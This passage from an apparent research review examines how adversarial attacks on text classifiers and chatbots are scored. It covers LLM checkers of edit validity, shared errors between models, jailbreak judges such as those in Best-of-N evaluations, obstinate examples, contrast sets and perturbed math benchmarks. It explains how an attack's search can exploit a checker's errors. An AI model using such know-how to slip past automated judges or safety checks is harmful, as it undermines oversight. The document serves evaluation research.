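Some of the increase is real, because a filter cannot recover valid edits that the attack never tried. But BAE's rise from 2.2% to 82.8% on SST-2 is hard to believe, because Chiang and Lee found that BAE has very few synonyms to choose from. Many of the new successes are probably bad edits that the checker wrongly accepted.

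A second check by GPT-4 supports this. Averaged over four attacks, the search that included the checker had success rates of 52.3% on Rotten Tomatoes and 61.8% on SST-2. Counting only the examples that GPT-4 accepted gives the corrected rates reported earlier, 37.8% and 42.5%, so GPT-4 rejected about three in ten of the successes that the checker had passed. The checker also passed an edit to a Yelp review that looks bad, in which BAE changed "it really wasn't worth seeing" to "it almost wasn't needed seeing". Zhou and colleagues present this edit as an improvement on what BAE produced without the checker.

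A checker used inside an attack's search has many chances to be wrong. Suppose an attack can find 20 bad edits that change the victim's prediction, and the checker wrongly accepts each with 5% probability, independently of the others. If the checker only filters the edit that the attack returns, a bad edit gets through 5% of the time. If the checker runs inside the search, the attack can try all 20, and the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

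Newer studies handle this risk differently. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) applies the same method to attacks on programs that read computer code, training a local model on more than 50,000 examples that GPT-4 had scored for naturalness. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, reworded questions to make a language model give answers that its source documents did not support. A rewording counted only if a judge model found that the original and reworded questions entailed each other. Running this test on thousands of candidates would have taken too much computation, so for the attacks that swap words they used a simpler similarity score during the search and the judge only for the final count. The search therefore cannot exploit the judge's errors.

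In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), one language model edits a text to remove a suspicious feature while keeping the text's label, and another checks whether the label is still correct. If the second model rejects the edit, the first receives the reasons and tries again, up to a set limit. This should produce better edits, but repeated attempts also favour edits that exploit the checker's weaknesses, so the final texts need a separate check.

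### What 92% agreement leaves out

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested judge models on restaurant reviews that people had already labelled. The study needed edits that changed one opinion in a review, such as the opinion of the food, but not another, such as the opinion of the service. Crowd workers had written the edits, and five others had labelled both opinions in every original and edited review.

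Two language models compared 529 pairs of texts without being told which text had been edited or what the edit was meant to change. In 92% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of human workers on whether an opinion was the same in both texts. A single worker agreed with the majority of the other four about as often (90–91%). Qwen3-32B agreed with the human majority in only 77–84% of pairs, mostly because it reported changes that the workers had not seen.

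Klein accepted an edit only if both models classified the intended opinion as changed and the other as unchanged, and detected no other major change of meaning and no loss of fluency. According to the human labels, 89 of the edits failed to change the intended opinion. The rule rejected 84% of these, but also half of the 440 correct edits. It accepted about 220 correct edits and 14 failed ones, so 94% of the accepted edits were correct.

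Klein also planted errors in edited product reviews that both models had previously accepted. Both models accepted only 6–8% of edits that reversed an opinion. But gpt-oss-120b alone accepted 58–68% of edits that made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker, and both models accepted 70–88% of edits that changed a minor fact. The rule allows minor changes by design, which is reasonable for sentiment. But changing a year can reverse the label in fact-checking, so the same rule would let through many label-changing examples there.

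### From error rates to a success rate

The failed edits in Klein's test left a label unchanged when they should have changed it, so the error rates may not carry over exactly to attacks. The error rates still show how a checker of this quality could affect a corrected success rate. Suppose an attack changes a classifier's prediction on 810 of 900 reviews, and the checker accepts 50% of valid examples and 16% of invalid ones.

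| Share of successes that are valid | True corrected success rate | Rate the checker reports | Accepted examples that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 42% | 97% |
| 40% | 36% | 27% | 68% |
| 10% | 9% | 17% | 26% |

The checker halves the score of the best attack and nearly doubles that of the worst, which reduces the difference between them from ninefold to less than two and a half times. The last column also shows that Klein's 94% depended on the test set, where 83% of the edits were already correct. If the same rule were applied to a poor attack, most of the examples it accepted would be invalid.

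Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge that accepts nearly everything seems accurate when most answers are correct. If 95% of edited texts are valid, a checker that accepts all of them is 95% accurate without distinguishing valid texts from invalid ones. A study should therefore report separately how often its checker accepts valid texts and how often it accepts invalid ones.

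The general correction formula given earlier can recover the true success rate from those two rates, but the rates are themselves uncertain. Klein's 84% comes from 89 failed edits, so it has a margin of about eight points either way. That alone would leave the corrected success rate in the middle row of the table anywhere from about 20% to 46%. Running the checker on more texts would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the human labels. An extreme case is *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a judge to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the researchers had only three human-labelled examples of missing items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

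The direction of a checker's errors matters too. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model matched human labels on 86.4% of texts, but it labeled 748 non-hateful texts hateful and only 270 hateful texts non-hateful. An attack on a toxicity filter starts from toxic comments, so a checker with this bias would sometimes label a comment toxic after the edit had made it harmless, which would inflate the attack's score.

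### When the checker shares the victim's mistakes

An attack searches for texts that a model gets wrong, and a similar model used as the checker may get the same texts wrong. Sultana and colleagues, for example, attack language models used as classifiers and use a language model to judge whether the meaning stayed the same. Shared mistakes can raise or lower the count of successful attacks, depending on what the checker does.

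If the checker labels the edited text in isolation, it can reject valid attacks because it makes the same mistakes as the victim model. Suppose a review is still clearly negative, but an odd synonym makes the victim model classify it as positive. A checker with the same weakness also labels it positive and rejects the example as label-changing. If the checker were the victim model itself, it would reject every successful attack in a two-class task, and any classifier would appear perfectly robust.

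If the checker instead compares the two texts and the attack can search against it, attack success may be overcounted. The search may find a bad edit that the checker wrongly accepts, as BAE's results suggest.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models make the same mistake on ordinary text. They gave 15 open models true and false claims from five datasets, including IMDB reviews and the entailment set RTE. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

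p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one set of tests, which took the models' answers from their internal activations, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. If each model is wrong about 20% of false claims, the formula implies that the second model would miss 49% of the first one's errors if they are from the same family and 41% if they are not. If their errors were independent, it would miss 20%. Choosing a checker from another family therefore helps only a little. The measured difference was also small. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs.

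*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared wrong answers as correct.

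A different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that decision models such as Jev and ordinary language models make correlated errors, so combining them improved results only slightly.

None of these studies directly tests the danger for attack counts. A direct test would compare a checker from the victim's family with an unrelated one on the same human-labelled attacked texts. The closest evidence comes from Adversarial GLUE. Its texts were built to fool BERT and RoBERTa, and those whose labels people had confirmed also fooled models of other designs. A checker that relabelled those texts would probably have rejected some valid examples.

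### When success means a harmful answer

The same measurement problem affects tests of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. An attack in these tests succeeds if the chatbot gives a harmful answer, and an automatic judge usually decides whether it has. A judge that too readily calls answers harmful inflates the success rate, much as unchecked label changes do in text classification.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with people on 6,642 answers from four chatbots, covering five attack methods and 100 harmful requests. StrongREJECT, another judge, had already flagged every answer as harmful. The researchers and paid labellers then rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), counting 3 or more as harmful.

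By this standard, only 1,437 answers, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The share of flagged answers that people confirm is the judge's precision, which corresponds to an attack's validity rate. Multiplying the raw success rate by the precision gives the corrected rate. In one comparison, the attack Best-of-N had the highest raw success rate and the lowest corrected one.

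Best-of-N collects up to 10,000 answers to a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. If all 10,000 answers are harmless and the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will raise about ten false alarms on average, and almost certainly at least one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request before declaring success. If the judge's precision is 22% and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one flagged answer is a real success rises from 22% with one flagged answer to 71% with five. The errors are probably not independent, since answers to the same request tend to be similar.

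The correction can only lower a success rate, because people did not read the answers that StrongREJECT had rated harmless and so could not find any harmful ones among them. The labels measure whether the chatbot complied, not whether its answer would have worked, so some confirmed successes may pose little real danger.

The "coin flip" in the title refers to four other judges, whose accuracy was often close to 50% on a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers. This reflects their accuracy on hard cases rather than in general, because the set contains only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, which leaves out most of the plain refusals that a judge can easily recognise.

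The judges also shared many mistakes. On answers that the other three had all misjudged, one judge's accuracy was 17%, far worse than guessing. Averaging the judges' scores did not solve the problem, and for several kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

### When machine labels change the conclusion

A checker can make many mistakes without changing a study's result if the differences being measured are large enough. In the pilot study by Zhou and colleagues, for example, using GPT-4 instead of people changed only the result for second place, which was close.

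*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured this risk in social science. It used 18 language models to label texts for 37 tasks from published studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos express more right-wing economic views than another's. The conclusions differed from those based on human labels about 31% of the time with the best models and about half the time with small models.

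The risk was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance, where error rates approached 70%. The model's accuracy on the task accounted for 8% of the variation in risk that the researchers could explain, and the wording of its instructions accounted for less than 1%. Comparing two attacks' validity rates is the same kind of test, so a small difference based only on machine labels is weak evidence that one attack produces more valid examples.

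Baumann and colleagues also found that using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30–40% for methods that mixed human and machine labels without correcting for the machine's errors. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended level, but could raise the rate of missed real effects by as much as 60 percentage points. Modest differences are also easy to miss with only a few human labels.

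### Combining a human sample with machine checks

A small human-checked sample can show which kinds of edit are safe to use. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) used 23 persuasion techniques to rewrite claims. An annotator checked 30 rewrites per technique against the evidence, and the researchers dropped every technique that preserved the true label in 80% or fewer of its rewrites. The remaining 15 techniques preserved it in 90.22% of their sampled rewrites, and in most of the failures the label became ambiguous rather than reversed.

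The 90.22% figure is probably a little too high, because the same sample was used both to choose the techniques and to measure them. A technique whose true rate of keeping the label is 80% has about a 43% chance of scoring above 80% on 30 examples, and it is then kept with a score that is too high. Checking a fresh sample from the chosen techniques would remove this bias.

For estimating a success rate, a method called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares with the earlier correction formula, starts from the human result and uses the machine only to adjust it:

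estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate on all texts − machine rate in the sample).

Suppose people read 100 randomly chosen successes and find 40 valid. The checker accepts 33 of the same 100 but only 30% of all the successes, which suggests that the sample has a slightly higher share of valid examples than the full set. With λ = 1, the estimate falls from 40% to 37%. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ is near zero for a useless checker. Unlike the earlier formula, the method needs a new human sample for each attack or model, but it doesn't assume that the checker's error rates stay the same across them.

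The benefit of adding machine verdicts to human labels depends on r, the correlation between the two. With a very large number of machine verdicts, n human labels become as informative as n / (1 − r²) human labels alone. If 40% of the successes are valid, a checker with the error rates of Klein's rule has an r of about 0.37, so 100 human labels would be as informative as about 115. A checker that judged 92% of valid and 92% of invalid examples correctly would have an r of about 0.84, and the same 100 labels would be as informative as about 330.

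## What if the label changes and the model does not notice?

An edit that changes the true label can show that a classifier fails to respond to a change that matters, but not that it is too sensitive to harmless changes. For example, the classifier might still predict "positive" after "best screen work" becomes "worst screen work". Chen and colleagues call such texts obstinate adversarial examples. They call the ordinary kind, where a harmless edit changes the prediction, fickle.

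They illustrate both with two Quora questions, "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" BERT correctly classified the pair as duplicates with 92.2% confidence. The table shows two edits to the first question.

| Edit | True label | BERT's prediction | Kind of example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "digital" to "digitized" | Duplicate | Not duplicate (92.3%) | Fickle |
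| "difference" to "sameness" | Not duplicate | Duplicate (97.6%) | Obstinate |

The second edit reversed the question, yet BERT became more confident in its old answer.

### Why curing one fault can cause the other

Defences against ordinary attacks train a model to give the same answer to a text and to everything within a certain distance of it. Suppose the distance is the number of replaced words. Swapping "best" for "worst" is a distance of one and reverses a review, while swapping three words for close synonyms is a distance of three and preserves its label. A model trained to give the same answer after any three replacements will resist the synonyms but misclassify the review with "worst". Avoiding that error requires a cut-off of zero, which gives no protection against the synonyms, so no cut-off works for both edits.

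Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. A distance measure avoids the problem only if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. They proved that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify a new input by copying the label of the nearest known example.

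They tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A program altered 100 digits to resemble other digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit is more than fifty times the change in the panda demonstration. One of the researchers altered another 50 digits by hand under the same limit. Forty people then labelled the images, and at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

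One published defence had a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change within this limit could shift the model from the original label. The model kept the original label on 96% of the program's images, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the correct labels had not changed.

An undefended model gave the same label as people for 51% of the program's images that had become a different digit, while five defended models did so for 8% to 27%. All six models were 99% accurate on unaltered digits, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference. Some of the defences were not designed for changes this large, but Tramèr and colleagues found that even training against much smaller changes made models worse at recognising the new digits. They used MNIST because it was the only image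 task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, so the size of the effect on other tasks is uncertain.

### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in text, using the entailment dataset MNLI and the duplicate-question dataset QQP. They trained models with SAFER, a defence that randomly replaces words with synonyms during training. Then they ran two attacks. The synonym attack could replace any number of words and succeeded if the prediction changed. The antonym attack could replace one word with its opposite and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same.

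The table shows the attacks' success rates against BERT, so lower is better. A2T is a more conventional defence that trains on successful attacks, and Chen and colleagues propose the method in the last row.

| Training | Synonym attack, MNLI | Antonym attack, MNLI | Synonym attack, QQP | Antonym attack, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
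| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced Adversarial Training | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER made synonym attacks succeed much less often but raised the success rate of antonym attacks by five or six points, and by 11 points with RoBERTa on MNLI. BERT's accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed.

The trade-off does not always occur. A2T also made synonym attacks on BERT succeed less often, without making antonym attacks succeed more often. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negation instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

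Some of SAFER's harm may also come from bad synonyms. Chen and colleagues describe their synonym lists as nearest neighbours in the GloVe word vectors and do not mention counter-fitting the vectors to push opposites apart. If they used the unadjusted vectors, SAFER may have directly trained the models to ignore some reversals, because of opposites in the synonym lists.

The antonym success rates are also uncorrected, because nobody read the edited texts. Chen and colleagues left out neutral pairs and non-duplicate questions, whose labels an antonym is unlikely to change, but some of the remaining swaps must still preserve the label. For example, changing "great" weather to "bad" weather left an entailment intact. A model that still predicts "entailment" there is right, but the attack counts as a success. The attack also searches for swaps that leave the prediction unchanged, so with an accurate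 model it will tend to find those that preserve the label. The true rate of obstinate errors is therefore lower than the rates in the table, though comparisons between models that faced the same attack are more reliable.

Balanced Adversarial Training tries to correct both faults by changing how the model represents texts internally. For each training text x, a program makes one version with synonyms, x₁, and one with an antonym, x₂. In the better of two variants, training adds a penalty proportional to

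max(0, d(x, x₁) + m − d(x, x₂)),

where d is the distance between two texts in the model's internal representation and m is a margin. The penalty falls as the synonym version moves closer to the original and the antonym version moves away. Distances run from 0 to 1, and Chen and colleagues set m to 1. The penalty therefore disappears only when the synonym version coincides with the original and the antonym version is as far away as possible.

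On MNLI, this reduced the success rate of antonym attacks from 57.5% to 34.3% and that of synonym attacks from 36.6% to 25.7%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. SAFER still defended much better against synonym attacks. The gain against antonyms is hard to interpret because the training treats every antonym swap as a change of meaning. A model could learn to change its answer whenever it meets a familiar antonym, even when the swap is harmless, and still be scored as more robust.

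### Contrast sets

Having experts write the edits avoids most of these problems. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who knew a dataset well to make small changes to its test items, usually ones that changed the correct label, and to record the new label. One item pairs an argument against school uniforms with the claim that they should be worn. Changing "worn" to "banned" makes the same argument support the claim.

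Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. The experts wrote their edits without consulting a model's predictions, so the results show how models handle typical meaningful edits rather than the worst ones an attack can find. The table gives results for four of their ten datasets. A model is consistent on an item if it answers the original and all its edited versions correctly.

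| Dataset | Task | Original score | Score on edits | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |

(DROP's first two scores give partial credit for overlapping answers.)

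To check whether the edited items were simply harder, researchers who had not written them answered samples from four datasets. On IMDB, their accuracy was 94.3% on the original items and 93.9% on the edited items. The largest drop across the four datasets was 6.8 points.

The IMDB figures also give an approximate rate of obstinate errors. If BERT classified 93.8% of the originals correctly, and both the original and the edited version correctly in 77.8% of cases, then it classified the original correctly but the edit incorrectly in 16%. Because there are only two classes and the edit reverses the label, BERT's prediction did not change in these cases. They make up about 17% of the reviews it had first classified correctly.

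For most datasets, an expert took one to three minutes per edit. At that rate, 1,000 edits would take 17 to 50 hours, a modest amount of work for a test set with deliberately changed labels.

### Training on attacks with the wrong label

Developers often add successful attacks to a model's training data, with the original labels, to try to make the model more robust. If an attack has changed the true label, this trains the model to keep predicting the old one, which is an obstinate error. For example, one TextFooler edit changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals" in a positive review. Training on the edited review with the old label teaches a model to treat the new phrase as praise.

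Morris and colleagues tested how training on adversarial examples affects a BERT sentiment classifier. From 9,595 film-review sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 successful examples, and their stricter version, TFAdjusted, produced 825. They added each set to a copy of the original data and trained five models on each combined dataset. The TextFooler examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while the TFAdjusted examples slightly raised it.

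Wrong labels are a plausible cause of the loss. If a fifth of the TextFooler examples had changed sentiment, about 9% of the enlarged training set would have been mislabelled. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the examples' quality from the effect of their number, since TextFooler supplied nine times as many. A random sample of 825 TextFooler examples would have made a fairer comparison.

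Training on either set did not make the models significantly more robust when Morris and colleagues attacked them again. Jin and colleagues had reported that such training helped, but robustness varied so much between training runs that Morris and colleagues suspect the earlier result came from a single lucky run. They did not test whether the models had become worse at recognising reversals, the harm that mislabelled examples would be most likely to cause.

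### Mathematics problems with a new answer

In a two-class task, a model that misclassifies a text whose label has been reversed must have given the old label. Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so checking whether the model repeats the old answer can help to distinguish a model that missed the edit from one that cannot solve the new problem.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of school competition problems. They made two versions of each problem, each with a small edit that changed the answer. The original method still works on the "simple" version but not on the "hard" one. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, they are chosen in order and the second must sit next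 to both the first and the third, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original condition and answered 1/12.

Twelve doctoral students wrote the edits and checked their own work, and another annotator independently checked each answer. The researchers also reviewed every problem where the model o1-mini disagreed with the recorded answer.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Errors on hard edits that repeat the original answer |
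|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |

Most of the drop on hard edits did not come from repeating the old answer. For o1-mini, the nine repeats account for at most 3 of the 16 points lost. The hard versions were designed to need more difficult mathematics, so some drop is expected.

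A model can also apply the old method to the new problem and reach a different wrong answer. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised assumptions, methods or goals. If the 40% figure is right, such errors would explain about half of o1-mini's drop, but with a sample of 20, the true share could be about 20 points higher or lower.

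Showing a model the original problem with its solution had mixed effects on its answers to the hard version. It corrected 57 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors and introduced 27 new ones. For o1-mini, it corrected 24 errors and introduced 24. Some of these changes may have occurred only because the models do not always give the same answer twice.

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) focused on models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They added unusual conditions to competition problems so that the answer changed. Qwen3-32B scored 72.8% on original problems from AIME, an American competition, and 29.6% on the edited ones. With extended reasoning turned off, it scored 43.4% on the edited problems. Most of the other models also did worse with extended reasoning, though several of the differences were within the margin of error.

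The quality of these edits is less certain. One language model proposed 1,100 edited problems, which a second model (o4-mini) and then a person with mathematical expertise cut to 84. But o4-mini gave the recorded answer to only 19% of the AIME problems it had helped approve. Some recorded answers may be wrong, although the low score could also reflect that checking a proposed solution is easier than finding one.

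### Edits whose answers a program can check

*ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) swaps a problem's answer with one of the numbers in the problem, so the new answer is already known. If 12 pens at $3 each cost $36, the reversed problem gives the price and the total and asks for the number of pens, which must be 12. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, writes the new problem in one call and solves it in another. The program keeps the problem only if the solution matches the known answer.

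Reversal had no consistent effect on scores. DeepSeek-R1-32B's score fell from 56.8% to 37.5% on AIME 2024 problems, while Gemma3-27B's rose from 16.4% to 43.6% on AIME 2025 problems. The filter may partly explain the gains, since it removes any problem that Gemini 3 Flash can't solve.

Models sometimes gave the original answer to the reversed problem, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as a sign of memorisation. However, the reversed problem states the original answer as one of its facts, so a model that answers "36" to the question about pens may have copied that number. *MatheMagic* (2025) offers a cleaner test because it changes the rules of arithmetic. Models still gave the standard answer more often than chance would explain, and this tendency was strongest in less capable models.

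Automatic rewriting can also make the recorded answers wrong. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined three earlier methods and found that only 80%, 81% and 87% of their rewritten MATH problems had correct recorded answers. The 81% figure was for ITD, even though that method only rewords problems and is meant to preserve their numerical relations and calculations. A perfect model would score about 81% on the ITD set, and a researcher could mistake the missing 19 points for evidence that the model had memorised the original problems.

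*RePro* instead translates each rewritten problem into the formal language of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and keeps the problem only if Lean accepts a proof of its answer. This method produced usable versions of only 59% of the MATH problems. Lean can't check that the formal statement matches the English one, so a language model compares them three times and must approve the match every time. A correct proof of the wrong problem could still get through if the model makes the same mistake each time.

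### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) found a similar fault in more recent models. It used 30 well-known riddles, with a few words changed in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, so the solver only has to count the days.

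Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the edited versions, while 100 people scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the edited versions. About 91% of the models' errors on edited riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

Memorization seems to be part of the cause. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually switched to a literal answer when the trick was gone. None of the models used extended reasoning, so the test doesn't show how often they would make these mistakes with it.
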